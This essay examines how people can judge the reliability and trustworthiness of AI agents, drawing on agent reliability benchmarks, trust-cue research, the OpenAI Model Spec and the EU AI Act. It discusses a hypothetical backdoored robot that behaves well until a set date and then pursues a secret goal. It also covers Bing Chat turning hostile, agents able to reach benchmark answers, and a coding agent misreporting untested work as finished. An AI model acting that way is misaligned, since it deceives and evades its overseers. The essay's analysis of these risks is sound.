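Researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that call for web searches, files and calculations. τ-bench simulates airline customers who want to change bookings or get refunds. They used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, because others had found errors in the remaining 24.

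Outcome consistency is the simplest metric to compute. If *p* is the share of runs in which the agent completes a task, its score on that task is

(2*p* − 1)²

and the overall score is the average across tasks. Suppose an airline agent should approve a certain refund and does so in three of five attempts. Then *p* is 0.6 and the score is 0.04. Four approvals would give 0.36, and five would give 1. Five refusals would also give 1, because the agent is consistent even though it is wrong.

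Two agents that each complete 60% of tasks can therefore be very different to work with. One may complete the same 60 tasks out of 100 every time, so people can learn which tasks to give it. The other may have a 60% chance on every task, so people can't learn which ones it will complete. Five runs give only limited evidence for telling such agents apart. An agent with a 50% chance on every task would average 0.2 on this metric, because on some tasks four or all five runs would have the same outcome by luck.

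Consistency also matters when judging an agent's conduct. If a parole agent recommends releasing one inmate but not another with an identical record, the second inmate has a fair complaint, however accurate the agent is on average.

### What the agents scored

The group publishes its results on Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. Accuracy ranged from 16.7% to 80.0%, while the overall reliability score, which averages consistency, predictability and robustness, ranged only from 0.69 to 0.87. Safety has a separate score because an average could hide a rare disaster. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid progress in capability brought only small improvements in reliability.

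That conclusion depends partly on the scale. Even the least accurate agent scored 0.80 for outcome consistency, higher than ten of the other agents, because failing every time counts as consistent. No agent scored below 0.84 for robustness. Because scores start high, the rise from 0.69 to 0.87 closes more than half of the gap to a perfect score.

The separate metrics are more useful. Most agents handled tool failures well, but some did much worse when the researchers reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common safety violation. Models released since May 2026 may have different strengths and weaknesses.

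### Test results or the agent's own confidence

The predictability score is 1 minus the average squared difference between the agent's confidence and the result, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. An agent that reported 50% confidence after every task would always be off by 0.5 and would score 0.75. Nine of the 15 agents scored lower than that.

Newer models' confidence is much closer to their average success rate, but it can still be a poor guide to which tasks they failed. The most accurate agent completed 80% of its tasks. In pairs of one completed and one failed task, it was more confident about the completed one only 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The best agent on this measure scored 75%.

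Rabanser and colleagues ask whether people would trust agents more appropriately if they saw reliability estimates from tests instead of the agents' stated confidence. They leave the question to future user studies. Test results don't depend on an agent's knowledge of itself, but because they are averages, they can't establish whether the agent is right in a particular case.

The parole examiner could use both. A profile shows how much weight to give the agent's confidence, which is very little if that confidence separates successes from failures 54% of the time. If someone also ran the agent five times on the inmate's record, a three-to-two split would be a good reason to look more closely. Five identical answers would be weaker evidence that the agent is right, since it can repeat a mistake.

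### How one party's assessment becomes another's cue

Schlicker and colleagues' model of how one person uses cues also has a second level, which describes how assessments pass between people. Primary cues come directly from the system, such as the result of one's own test, while secondary cues come from someone else's assessment. For example, a designer tests the system and writes a manual, a certifier reads the manual and issues a label, a manager sees the label and recommends the system, and a user hears the recommendation. Information can also travel back, as when a user's bug report lowers the designer's opinion of the system.

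Secondary cues save people from repeating evaluations that they often lack the skill to do. But these cues can be deliberately false, as in the Volkswagen emissions scandal, honestly mistaken, like a colleague's ill-informed praise, or incomplete. Each party also applies its own standards. Managers may approve of a system because it promises to cut costs, but that gives an inmate affected by it no reason to trust it.

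An omission by the designer could spread to others who endorse the agent. Suppose that 10 in 100 inmates would reoffend if released, and a parole agent predicts that none of the 100 will. It is right 90% of the time but misses every inmate who would reoffend. The designer reports only the 90% accuracy. The certifier requires 85%, accepts the designer's figure and issues a label, and the prison service buys the agent because of the label. The examiner now has three endorsements, but only the designer tested the agent.

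Suppose the examiner starts with even odds that an agent is good, and each endorsement is three times as likely for a good agent as for a bad one. Three independent endorsements would raise the odds to 27 to 1, a 96% chance that the agent is good. But if the certifier and the prison service only repeated the designer's figure, the three endorsements would count as one, and the chance would be 75%.

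The reliability study had an error of its own near the start of such a chain. The outcome consistency formula in the paper's first version, from February 2026, gave zero to every task on which the five runs weren't unanimous, so an agent that succeeded four times out of five scored the same as one that succeeded about half the time. *New Paper*, a summary for general readers by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, used this version when it reported outcome consistency of 30% to 75%. The group also drew on it in Princeton University's *RFC AI Agent Security*, a response to a request for information.

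Four readers independently noticed the mistake. The corrected scores run from 0.55 to 0.87, although they also include newer models. The group still finds that agents are inconsistent, but a company that had based its minimum score on the old figures would have to set a new one.

The group also found that agents could reach GAIA's answers during the tests, for example through a file in a folder they could open. Readers could catch the faulty formula because the researchers had published it, whereas a label that said only "reliable" would have given them nothing to check.

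Schlicker and colleagues recommend that any "trustworthy AI" label come with a summary of the standards behind it, since shoppers already misread labels such as "fair trade". They also suggest expiry dates for cues that can become outdated, such as performance figures. A virus detector, for example, loses accuracy as the virus mutates.

### Who can vouch for a complex system

Often no single person knows enough to vouch for a system. Devitt's example is a drone that maps coastlines with a sensor that records many wavelengths of light. An operator may be able to confirm that the drone is in the right place and the sensor is working, but not that the map is accurate.

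Devitt proposes that people rely on groups that have earned trust in the field: regulators who set the limits of safe operation and license operators, companies that design and build the system, and teams that run it. The system must also be used in conditions that suit it. The proposal adapts the philosopher David Hume's view that people should believe testimony only if they have seen for themselves that the speaker tends to tell the truth. A passenger can't inspect an aircraft's software, but may know that the regulator, manufacturer and airline have good records.

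Those records concern earlier systems. Devitt concedes that a good team can build something so new that the team's past successes are weak evidence, and people then need other arguments for trusting it. The groups also add less evidence than they seem to if they all rely on the same documents. A regulator that runs its own tests provides much more evidence than one that only reads the company's test results.

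### Agents that people can't follow

Devitt hypothesizes that trust rises with an agent's competence up to roughly the human level, then falls as the agent's decisions become too hard for people to understand. She says this still needs testing. Her example is the 2016 match between the Go champion Lee Sedol and the program AlphaGo. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo played a stone that shocked Lee so much that he left the table. The move turned out to be very strong, but he had no way to evaluate it at the time.

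Another of Devitt's examples suggests that the curve can't be that simple. Many people follow Google Maps without knowing how it works. This doesn't seem to bother them, and they find out whether they have arrived. Lack of understanding may reduce trust mainly when a decision looks wrong and its result is slow to appear. Researchers could test this by giving people equally accurate advice that they can or can't understand, with and without quick feedback.

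If trust does fall in this way, it may be for a reason that was sound when agents were less accurate. Suppose an agent is right in 950 of 1,000 recommendations, and that 20 of the correct ones and 40 of the 50 errors look wrong to an expert. A recommendation that looks wrong is then right only a third of the time, so the expert should doubt it. Suppose a better agent is right 995 times, but 100 of its correct recommendations and four of its five errors look wrong to the expert. A recommendation that looks wrong is now right 96% of the time. The expert disagrees with the better agent more often and is usually mistaken when they do. Only a record of outcomes can show the expert which of the two agents they are dealing with.

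A record like that can justify relying on an agent, but it doesn't show whether a particular decision was right. Devitt imagines a software commander that orders soldiers to a place that makes no sense to them and seems to put civilians at unnecessary risk. She argues that they ought not to trust it, even if it makes better decisions than human officers. Soldiers must refuse an order that is obviously unlawful, so they need to be able to understand the reason for an order.

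### Good records and later changes

Devitt's other argument, which uses a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, applies even to agents whose behaviour people understand well. A thing is "grue" if someone examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Until that date, every green emerald that anyone has found fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green", so the observations alone can't show which is true.

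In Devitt's version, malicious programmers build a robot that behaves perfectly until a set date, by which time it is deeply embedded in society, and then pursues a secret objective. It passes every test that regulators devise, and more testing before that date would not help. Suppose one robot in 1,000 is built this way. Honest robots pass every test too, so after 1,000 passes the chance that a robot is treacherous is still one in 1,000. Testing works much better against ordinary faults. A robot that failed 1% of tests at random would have about one chance in 23,000 of passing 1,000 in a row.

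We don't worry that emeralds will change colour, because nobody has a motive to make them do so and we know why they are green. Neither reason applies to a robot whose makers can change its software remotely. Evidence against a hidden switch has to come from outside the robot's record, such as from an inspection of how it works and strict control over who can alter it. People can also limit any damage by keeping the ability to shut it down.

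An agent's behavior can also change without any intent to deceive. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of Microsoft's Bing Chat, which in 2023 became hostile or declared its feelings for users in some long conversations. Microsoft responded by limiting the length of conversations. A tester who held only short ones could have missed the problem. Updates raise a similar difficulty, because one version's good record may not hold for the next. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating the tests at regular intervals.

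### Published rules for a model's behaviour

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that a consistent, robust and well-calibrated agent can still pursue goals its user doesn't want. To judge whether it acted rightly, people need a standard for its conduct, and some developers now publish one.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the 29 October 2026 version of the Model Spec, the company's standard. It has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty and transparency include being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. A coding agent that reported untested work as finished would fall short of this.

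Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) gives the example of a model helping someone compare job offers. The model may use a priority the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it states the assumption and lets the person correct it. If the model ranked the offers by working hours without saying so, the person could point to the rule it had broken.

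A published standard also helps people see where to direct a complaint. If the model broke a rule, the fault lies in its behavior. If it followed a rule that people find unacceptable, they can object to OpenAI, which wrote the rule. A user who rejects the Spec's principles could therefore think a model lacks integrity even if it follows the Spec perfectly.

The Spec is a limited cue to how a model will behave. It describes an aim that OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully meet, as CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* (2026) reports. Users also can't always tell whether a model has followed it, because developers who build products on OpenAI's models may give them instructions, within OpenAI's limits, that users don't see. An earlier post, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, describes test prompts for measuring how well models follow each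 principle, but OpenAI both writes the rules and grades the models, so the evidence comes from a single source.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the document solid overall but thinks many of its new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases. Maria's question about her dead husband is a difficult case, because honesty and care seem to call for different replies. To predict what a model would tell her, people would need to know which value takes priority and when.

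### Legal duties under the EU AI Act

Companies choose what to put in a behaviour specification, but the law can impose further obligations. In a case that Rabanser and colleagues describe, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline refused to pay and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay damages.

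The European Union's AI Act requires makers of systems it classes as high-risk to supply instructions for use. Under Article 13, these must cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, known circumstances in which it could cause harm and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups of people. An honest maker would use them to tell a clinic if its skin-cancer classifier works less well on dark skin.

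Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override or ignore that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to take effect for many systems on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force six days earlier postponed them. The rules for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III will apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. These uses include employment, education, credit and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review, so the rules would probably cover a parole agent. For systems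 built into products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the law firm VdA.

Even when the Act's rules apply, the power to override will protect people only if the overseer can tell which outputs to override. Schlicker and colleagues make this point and conclude that overseers need cues relevant to the decision in front of them. The overall accuracy figure in the instructions isn't specific to any one decision. Awareness of automation bias may not help much either. In the skin-lesion experiment, telling people about a weakness in the classifier did not make them noticeably more cautious.

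For most of the uses in Annex III, the Act also leaves it to the maker, rather than an outside body, to check whether a system meets the requirements. So a buyer who wants a second opinion has to test the system or pay someone else to do it.
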